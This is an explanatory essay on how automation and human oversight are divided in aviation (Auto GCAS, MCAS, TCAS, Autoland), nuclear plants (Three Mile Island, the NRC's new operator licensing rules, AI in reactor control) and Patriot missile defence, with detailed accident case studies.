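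### A pull-up at the last moment

A fighter pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented, concentrating on a target or passing out in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed worked with the Air Force and NASA to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

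The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or switch it off.

Older systems only warned the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a Defense Department analysis that found the rate of these accidents had not fallen despite several such warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

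Warnings also have to come so early that pilots find them a nuisance. In tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. They regarded a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react, so a warning that leaves enough time comes at least half a second too early, and pilots tend to switch off systems that keep interrupting them. A computer can act within the 1.5 seconds because it doesn't need that reaction time. Nuclear plants also shut down automatically when operators would be too slow.

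Uber's braking delay had a similar purpose, but it always lasted one second, whether or not the car could still stop in time afterwards. Auto GCAS instead calculates how long it can wait and still recover the aircraft, allowing for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre.

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order:

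1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but the designers ranked it last among their aims. If the aims conflict, they would rather the system miss a rescue than endanger a pilot who was in no danger. They aimed to prevent about 98% of these accidents.

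By autumn 2010, the Air Force's research laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. This record suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 560, by the rule used earlier for error-free trials, but only for conditions like those tested. The Air Force began using the system on operational F-16s in 2014, 30 years after development started.

### Counting the saves

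In one rescue, a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over 15,000 feet to below 4,400 feet while an instructor in another aircraft repeatedly radioed "Two recover." The F-16 then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

Lockheed says the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed still used its figures in December 2026, when it announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both counts already exceed an earlier Air Force forecast, reported by Shapiro, of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service.

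To count a save, someone has to judge that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious close to the ground, as in two cases over Nevada described in Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. It is harder when a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, the errors pilots worried about most.

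### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS, according to ASASI's presentation on the system, *Distrust of Automation* (2017). To find out what changed their minds, Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had experience with it for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly and because it flew a manoeuvre they already knew from training.

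Pilots could also see when the system was about to act. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as a collision approaches, and they meet when the system takes over. This gives an alert pilot a chance to pull up first, and shows that the aircraft's sudden movement is a rescue and not a fault.

When asked how much automation they would accept, 65% of the test pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. In the study by Niedober and colleagues, 80% of 15 engineers chose the same level. The two groups may have agreed partly because they had worked on the project and knew the system unusually well. Niedober and colleagues warned that pilots new to the system might object.

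Later research therefore studied pilots in ordinary squadrons. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots. The results supported a model that links pilots' use of Auto-GCAS to how useful and easy to use they think it is. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational pilots over the first year. Among other topics, the interviews covered the system's reputation and how it affected the pilots' flying.

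Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues point out that pilots who expect a rescue every time may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows to judge how low they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Auto GCAS doesn't require a pilot who has passed out to know anything, but a conscious pilot needs to know when not to rely on it. This system literacy includes knowing that Auto GCAS will miss some collisions and is not a combat aid.

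### What the 737 MAX pilots faced

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some rare conditions. To make it feel like the older models, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which acted without the pilot's approval. Albright (2019) writes in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing chose MCAS partly to avoid a new type of certification and extra pilot training.

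MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a misaligned sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started to push the nose down. The captain raised it again using the switches on his control column, but each time he stopped, MCAS activated again after five seconds. He countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea,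 killing all 189 people on board.

Pilots could stop MCAS by turning off two switches that powered the tail's electric motor, but the Lion Air crew never did. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because it expected crews to treat a fault as a "runaway stabiliser", a known emergency in which the tail keeps moving without a command. But a runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, while MCAS stopped and started. The crew was also dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments.

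Boeing had assumed, following US government guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the findings of Indonesian investigators. Boeing also had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator. It had rated the hazard "major", a category below "catastrophic", which helped justify relying on one sensor. The Indonesian investigators found that the accident had disproved the assumptions behind this rating. US congressional investigators later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

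The same aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the evening before. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the motor and landed safely. They did not report everything that had happened, so the next crew boarded without a full account of the problem. Bellamy (2019) reports that the investigators listed 89 findings and did not single out one cause. The findings included failures in design, certification, training and pilot reporting.

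### Why telling pilots was not enough

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told airlines how to recognise and stop the unwanted nose-down movement. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. The crew turned off the tail's motor, as the new instructions required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail extremely hard to move with the hand-operated wheel. The crew turned the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

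American investigators argued that this crew had also made mistakes, such as leaving the engines at take-off power, which let the speed build up. Better training might have saved the flight. Albright worried that blaming the design would hide the need for more training, and that need was real. But a single faulty sensor should not require two people to diagnose an unfamiliar problem and respond in the right order within seconds, at low altitude and with several warnings sounding.

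Withholding information from pilots made the faulty design of MCAS more dangerous, but supplying it did not make the design acceptable. If Boeing had designed MCAS to compare both sensors, it would not have pushed the nose down on the Lion Air flight, even if Boeing had told pilots nothing. The crew would still have had a false stall warning and conflicting displays. The Ethiopian crew had been told what to do and still lost control of the aircraft.

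Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. In November 2020, the FAA ended the US grounding and ordered changes to the design, procedures and training. The table compares MCAS before and after these changes with Auto GCAS.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A predicted collision with mapped terrain | A high reading from one sensor | A high reading, if both sensors agree |
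| How often it acts | Until the aircraft clears the terrain | Again and again while the reading stays high | Once for each high-angle event |
| How a pilot can resist it | Override it or switch it off | Counter each command, or turn off the tail's motor | Pull on the control column, which can always overcome it |
| What pilots learn about it | Its cues, its limits and how to override it | Not in the pilots' manual | Its behaviour, in manuals and simulator sessions |

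A cockpit alert now warns the crew when the two sensors disagree. Most 737 MAX aircraft had lacked a working version because Boeing's software had mistakenly linked the alert to an optional display. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* explains that the agency also required some of the tail's wiring to be rerouted, and each aircraft to undergo a sensor test and a check flight before returning to service. Boeing revised the emergency checklists, and every pilot had to complete simulator training before flying the aircraft, which included responding to a failed sensor and moving the tail by hand. Boeing had previously argued that a short computer course was enough for pilots who already flew the older 737.

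A false trigger also does more harm in MCAS than in Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS acts when its data indicate that the aircraft will otherwise hit the ground, and its manoeuvre takes the aircraft away from the ground. MCAS could act soon after take-off in an aircraft that was climbing normally, and it pushed the nose down. A system like MCAS needs much stronger protection against bad data before anyone lets it override a pilot.

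### Two instructions over Überlingen

A pilot may also receive conflicting instructions from a machine and a person. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), another rule-based system, issues instructions to climb or descend, which the crew carries out on most aircraft. When two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, their units exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

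On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and some of his equipment was down for maintenance. He noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

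The controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions because the system did not send them to his screen, so the cockpit had newer information than he did. *Developing a training program for the traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (2013) explains that once a collision is imminent, TCAS is assumed to have better and more current data than ground control. That is one reason to obey TCAS. A stronger reason is that it protects both aircraft only if neither crew acts against its instruction. If one crew obeys a controller who contradicts TCAS, the other crew's correct response can lead to a collision.

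German investigators criticised the Russian crew for descending against the TCAS instruction, but also found that the international rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some of the guidance available to the crew gave them reason to think that the controller had priority. A similar conflict between instructions had nearly caused a collision over Japan the year before. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A controller who learns of such an instruction must stop directing that aircraft until the risk of collision has passed.

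No crew could have settled this question well in 36 seconds. Each crew also had to predict what the other would do, which was possible only if both followed a shared rule rather than their own judgement. TCAS cannot give an instruction about an aircraft without a working transponder (the radio that reports its position), and pilots need not follow an instruction that would endanger their own aircraft. Pilots also need to learn these limits beforehand.

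### Autoland

Garmin's Autoland can fly the rest of the journey, whereas Auto GCAS returns control within seconds and TCAS leaves it with the crew. Autoland too is rule-based automation. The FAA first certified it in 2020, for a small single-propeller Piper aircraft, and it is now available on several other light aircraft and small jets.

A pilot or passenger can start an emergency autoland system by pressing a button, and it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. The system chooses an airport by comparing distance, fuel, weather, terrain, and runway length and direction. The runway must have a suitable satellite-guided approach. The system flies there, reports its actions to air traffic control by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Screens show passengers what is happening. A pilot who recovers can take over again by disconnecting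 the autopilot.

Autoland has wide authority, since it picks the destination as well as flying the approach. Its designers did not need to show that it flies better than a healthy pilot, because when the only pilot on board is incapacitated, the usual alternative is a passenger trying to land with help over the radio. Passengers need to know little more than where the button is. Pilots must also know when the system can start by itself and how to cancel it. Controllers need to know that it may not follow their instructions and that they should clear other traffic out of its way.

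Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

Autoland's automated radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had remained able to fly and had chosen to leave the system on because of the mountains, cloud, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure. The flight was therefore an unusual case of full autonomy, since two qualified people were watching and able to intervene. One success cannot establish how reliable Autoland is, but this one shows that controllers may be misled when software infers a pilot's condition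 from a pressure reading. Here, the mistake only led them to treat the flight with more caution than it may have needed.

### Fewer pilots in airliners

If an aircraft can land itself when its pilot is unconscious, an airline might ask why it needs two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and "single-pilot operations", in which only one pilot would be on board for the whole flight.

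The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of flights where one pilot rests during the cruise and flights with only one pilot on board. In 2025 the study concluded that, with current cockpits, there was not enough evidence that letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise would be as safe as having two at the controls. The case for flying with only one pilot on board is weaker still, because there is no resting colleague to call on.

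The study covered several concerns besides a pilot losing consciousness. A pilot alone at the controls may become drowsy without anyone noticing, and sometimes needs to leave the seat. A resting colleague who has just woken may take many minutes to think clearly, which recreates the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. Two pilots also check each other's actions and share the work when something fails.

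Autoland can land an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, but a lone pilot facing a fault like the one on the Lion Air flight would still have to fly, diagnose the fault and work through the checklist without help. A second pilot does not guarantee a good outcome, since both 737 MAX crews that crashed had one. Still, the extra pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight reportedly helped its crew work out what to do. More automation may also leave each pilot with less practice at flying by hand.

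EASA requires equal safety, so a company that wants to remove a pilot must show that the new arrangement replaces everything the second pilot does. This is harder than proving that a machine can land. After the study, the agency began examining whether "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, could make two-pilot flights safer. If these systems prove reliable, they could later support a new case for smaller crews. Testing them first on two-pilot flights would provide evidence about their errors while a second pilot is still there to catch them.

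## Automatic shutdown and licensed operators in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants settled decades ago how to divide work between automatic equipment and human operators, while aviation regulators are still deciding how far automation can replace a pilot. Rule-based equipment, not AI, shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval, and licensed operators run the plant before and after. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a less demanding licence for operators of plants that can stay safe without operator action.

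### A vote among four sensors

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, which stops when control rods enter the core and absorb enough neutrons. In most American reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in within seconds. A power failure also cuts the current, so it stops the reactor too.

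The decision to shut down a reactor suits a simple machine because it may have to be made within seconds, and engineers can express the danger as a fixed limit on pressure, temperature or power. Shutting down also moves the reactor towards a safer state. A needless shutdown interrupts electricity production and puts some strain on equipment, whereas a missed one could damage the core. By contrast, a false trigger in Boeing's MCAS pushed a safely flying aircraft towards the ground.

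Sensors can fail, so many plants measure each quantity with four separate sensors and shut down when any two of them read above the limit. Suppose the pressure is normally 155 bar, the limit is 165, and one sensor has stuck at 155. If the pressure rises to 167, the other three sensors read above the limit, one more than needed, and the reactor shuts down. If the broken sensor has instead stuck at 170 while the pressure is normal, only that sensor reads above the limit, and the plant keeps running while technicians repair the sensor.

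The table shows the effect of voting, assuming for illustration that each working sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Any two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
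| Any two of four, with one stuck low | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Any two of four, with one stuck high | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 34 |

The calculation assumes that sensors fail independently. If a technician miscalibrates all four in the same way, they will be wrong together and the vote will not help. Designers therefore also use different kinds of measurement, so that a fault that the pressure sensors miss may still show up as a high temperature.

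### No operator action in the first minutes

A reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of its full-power level at first and about 1% a few hours later. Without cooling, this heat is enough to melt the core, so the protection system also starts emergency cooling pumps when it detects a loss of water.

Designers generally avoid relying on operators in the first minutes of an accident. In Britain and Germany, they customarily allow 30 minutes. A crew facing dozens of alarms needs time to work out what has failed, and if Bainbridge is right about sudden takeovers, they will probably start with a poor understanding of the plant's condition. Some newer designs allow far longer. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation.

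This practice limits what designers may assume about operators, but it does not stop operators from acting. A wrong action five minutes in can still damage a plant that needs no operator action for 30 minutes.

### How operators overrode the cooling at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water.

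The operators did not know about the leak. A light on their panel showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. They also had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so they watched the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure. That level was rising even as the system lost water, because steam was forming elsewhere.

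The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, since they would then lose control of the pressure. Less than three minutes after the emergency pumps started, they turned one off and reduced the flow from the other. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a backup valve. About half the core melted, although the containment building held most of the radioactive material.

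A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It put only part of the blame on them, finding that their training was seriously deficient and had not covered accidents with several failures at once. The manufacturer's simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced. The procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to silence the unimportant ones.

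In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew there had also reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and escaped damage, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The NRC's special inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the industry's main weakness was in its management rather than its hardware.

The Lion Air pilots needed to overcome a system that was acting on false data, whereas at Three Mile Island the automatic systems responded correctly and operators with false information overrode them. Being able to override a safety system therefore protects the public only if operators can tell what state the plant is in. American rules for new plants now require instruments that directly show whether important relief valves are open or closed, according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the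 role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

### What an operator's licence requires

The NRC already licensed operators before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but afterwards it tightened training, examinations and staffing. It also introduced the shift technical advisor, an engineer originally meant to help the crew recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions. The table gives the main requirements for conventional plants. The 80% pass mark comes from the NRC's examination standards and the other figures from its regulations.

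| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Initial examination | A written test, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test |
| Practice before the licence | At least five control actions that significantly affect the chain reaction or power |
| Length of the licence | Six years |
| Requalification | A training cycle of at most 24 months, with a written examination each cycle and an operating test every year |
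| Keeping the licence active | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
| Returning after a lapse | At least 40 hours on shift under supervision |
| Crew for a single operating reactor | At least two senior operators and two operators |

Operators usually train on a copy of their own control room. The eCFR describes a "plant-referenced simulator" as one that models the systems operators use there and lets them follow the plant's own procedures. Because a faulty simulator can teach the wrong response, the NRC (2026) rejected a request to drop the word "promptly" from the duty to correct simulator faults in its reply to public comments on its new rules.

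There is little direct evidence that simulator training improves performance in real accidents, because serious accidents are rare and every operator has to train, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. Unplanned shutdowns at American plants have become much less frequent since the early 1980s, but owners also improved equipment and maintenance, so training may explain only part of the change. Simulator tests also cover only the faults that examiners thought of. Even so, crews need simulators to practise handling a major loss of cooling water, because they cannot safely do so on a working reactor. The crew at Three Mile Island was unprepared for such an accident, and the reactor core partly melted.

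These requirements may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced a revision of the licensing rules for existing plants, alongside two new sets of rules for future ones.

### When a plant qualifies for a lighter licence

One of the new sets of rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group. Companies that want to build commercial reactors of any type can choose to follow it. It divides plants into those that depend on operators to control accidents and those that do not, which it calls "self-reliant-mitigation facilities".

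To join the self-reliant class, a company must show the NRC that its design has five properties, listed in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

1. The plant meets the safety criteria, including radiation dose limits, without human action to control an accident.
2. A systematic risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events, again without human action.
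3. No function that safety requires depends on a person.
4. No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would require someone to operate them by hand.
5. The backup layers of protection do not need any important human action.

The fourth property addresses what went wrong at Three Mile Island. A plant would not meet it if operators could plausibly misread an instrument and turn off cooling that the plant needed. Designers therefore have to consider that operators might do something harmful as well as fail to act, which a 30-minute rule alone does not require.

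An industry commenter asked for a time limit, such as 72 hours, after which a plant could rely on people and still qualify. The NRC refused because a fixed period would not suit every design. The plant must instead reach a defined safe condition without human help, however long that takes. This is the better test, because a plant that stayed safe for 72 hours and then needed a difficult repair would still depend on people.

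Operators at a self-reliant plant hold a general licence. The regulation itself grants it to anyone who works in the role and meets the conditions, so nobody has to apply. Operators at plants that depend on them need individual licences, even under Part 53.

| | Individual licence under Part 53 | General licence under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Each operator applies to the NRC | None; the plant reports operators' names once a year |
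| Medical requirements | Specific standards | No specific medical standards, but drug and alcohol rules apply |
| Examinations | The NRC reviews each examination beforehand | The NRC approves the programme and may attend |
| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
| Simulator practice | Cannot replace time on the job for staying proficient | Can count towards staying proficient |

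The NRC estimated that the general licence would save a plant about $2 million. Operators must still train on the plant's controls or a simulator, and anyone who fails a requalification examination must stop work until they pass a retake (eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*). Operators must also be able to interpret plant data, assess an emergency, shut down the reactor, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities (CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*).

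One commenter on the general licence argued that simulator requirements were too burdensome for people with no safety function. Another wanted medical standards like those for other operators. The NRC rejected both requests and told the second commenter that generally licensed operators would have minimal effect on safety.

That reply is convincing only if the safety analysis is right. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the eCFR, allows a plant to break a licence condition in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, and a generally licensed operator can approve it. Operators would most likely use this power when events had departed from the analysis, so simulator practice is reasonable even at a plant designed to need no help from them. The NRC also requires the plant to have someone with an engineering or science degree, or a professional engineer's licence,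 available to advise the crew, although this person may be elsewhere.

### Remote and autonomous reactors

Part 53 allows much more automation than older rules but still requires people to supervise the plant. According to the NRC, eligibility for the lighter licence depends on whether safety relies on the operator, not on how autonomous the plant is. Only licensed people may work a reactor's controls. A self-reliant plant must have enough of them to monitor it continually, and they must be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are.

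Licensed operators do not have to be on site. One operator may hold a licence for several similar reactors in different places if the same company runs them. A plant may also adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as changes in electricity demand. A person or an automatic system must be able to block any change in output that would threaten safety.

The other new set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, companies could propose remote or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC published the proposal in spring 2026. It apparently had not made the rules final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first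 major reactor change completed under a 2025 presidential order.

A company running a fleet of reactors could face the same problem as Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut, since a storm or grid failure might affect many of them at once. If the design lets every reactor reach a safe condition without human help, unanswered alarms mainly delay the return to service. If even a few reactors need a person's help, the company has to staff for the worst hour rather than the average one.

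### AI in reactor control

The automatic systems described so far follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. After an executive order of September 2026, the NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", but the NRC's *Super Intelligence* says the term covers the same technologies. The AI projects the NRC described in November 2026 are mostly for its own work, such as planning inspections and analysing reports of past incidents. The NRC named no power reactor that AI controls, though it did not say that none exists.

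The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds that existing regulations can generally accommodate AI. Its review of the regulations and more than 500 guides, published in October 2024, found that some areas, including testing, need clearer guidance. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a company that used AI in a safety system would have to test how the software malfunctions and whether it fails safely. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said the regulations were flexible enough, but that checking whether people can explain an AI system's behaviour was harder.

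Research and planning are ahead of approved use. An NRC workshop programme included a talk by an Idaho National Laboratory researcher on running advanced reactors autonomously (NRC). A commentary in Fierce Network reports that the agency is also studying how to evaluate continually adapting AI before anyone relies on it for safety.

Much of the caution comes from the difficulty of testing. Engineers can check a pressure limit by feeding in signals just above and just below it, but a trained model may respond to combinations of many readings, and nobody can try them all. The NRC also declined to name "digital software/controls" in Part 53 as a way to meet the fourth property, because it wanted highly robust protection against human error. In the same reply, it accepted that automation could help a plant qualify, so a company could still use software if it proved that its particular system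 was robust enough.

AI might enter reactor control first in tasks where a separate, fixed-rule system can override it. For example, it could choose how much electricity to produce while a system using conventional sensors enforced the safety limits. Operators would need to see each override, because repeated overrides could be an early sign of a fault.

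## Automatic missile defence and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air defence system that fires needlessly may kill a friendly crew, which is worse than the electricity lost when a reactor shuts down needlessly. Armies have still automated the decision to fire, because missiles can arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to approve each shot. The US Army's Patriot system, which entered service in 1984, shows the danger of doing so. Patriot is rule-based automation rather than AI, because its computer classifies objects in the sky by criteria that engineers programmed.

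### Seconds to decide, and many missiles at once

If 12 missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that checks them one at a time has five seconds for each. A saturation attack is designed to overwhelm the defence in this way. A crew that trusts the machine too little and insists on checking every shot may let missiles through. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, is one of the strongest critics of how the Army used it, but he accepts in *Patriot Wars* that saturation attacks call for a high level of automation.

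The Army took Patriot's automatic firing logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which puts the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator "on the loop". The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Operators see a symbol on their screens showing how the computer has classified an object, and they can check whether the object has answered an electronic identification signal. They can add any information they have from headquarters and other units. But Hawley describes the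 automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's reasoning before it reaches a conclusion.

The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast for semi-automatic operation. Scientists later disputed how many of them Patriot had hit, but Hawley says the Army came home overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode.

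### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the US Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

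Two ways of identifying the aircraft also failed. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit did not necessarily display, so it did not answer the encrypted signal that Patriot uses to recognise friendly aircraft. All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted code as well, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off from the wider network, although people were still making the decisions.

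The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. Better training could have taught a crew with a minute to hold fire, but might have done little for a crew with a few seconds.

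The crew had followed its rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

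There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Central Command's, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery itself. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile, and headquarters ordered two missiles launched.

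In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track. An officer at headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

If Hawley is right, the new safeguard gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire, and it depended on one officer remembering a setting at another site. Central Command's account points to a different weakness, which is that the second report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed because the two batteries had the same kind of radar and software. Neither account gives the number of seconds available.

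An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence against the track was much clearer afterwards. Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable one. It also identified three main failings:

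- The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.
- Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles into a sky full of friendly aircraft.

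Patriot shot down two of about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly 1 in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had been the same, only about 1 engagement in 450 would have been against friendly aircraft. The same system can therefore deserve a crew's trust in one war but not in another, depending on how many missiles the enemy fires, and operators need to know which situation they are in.

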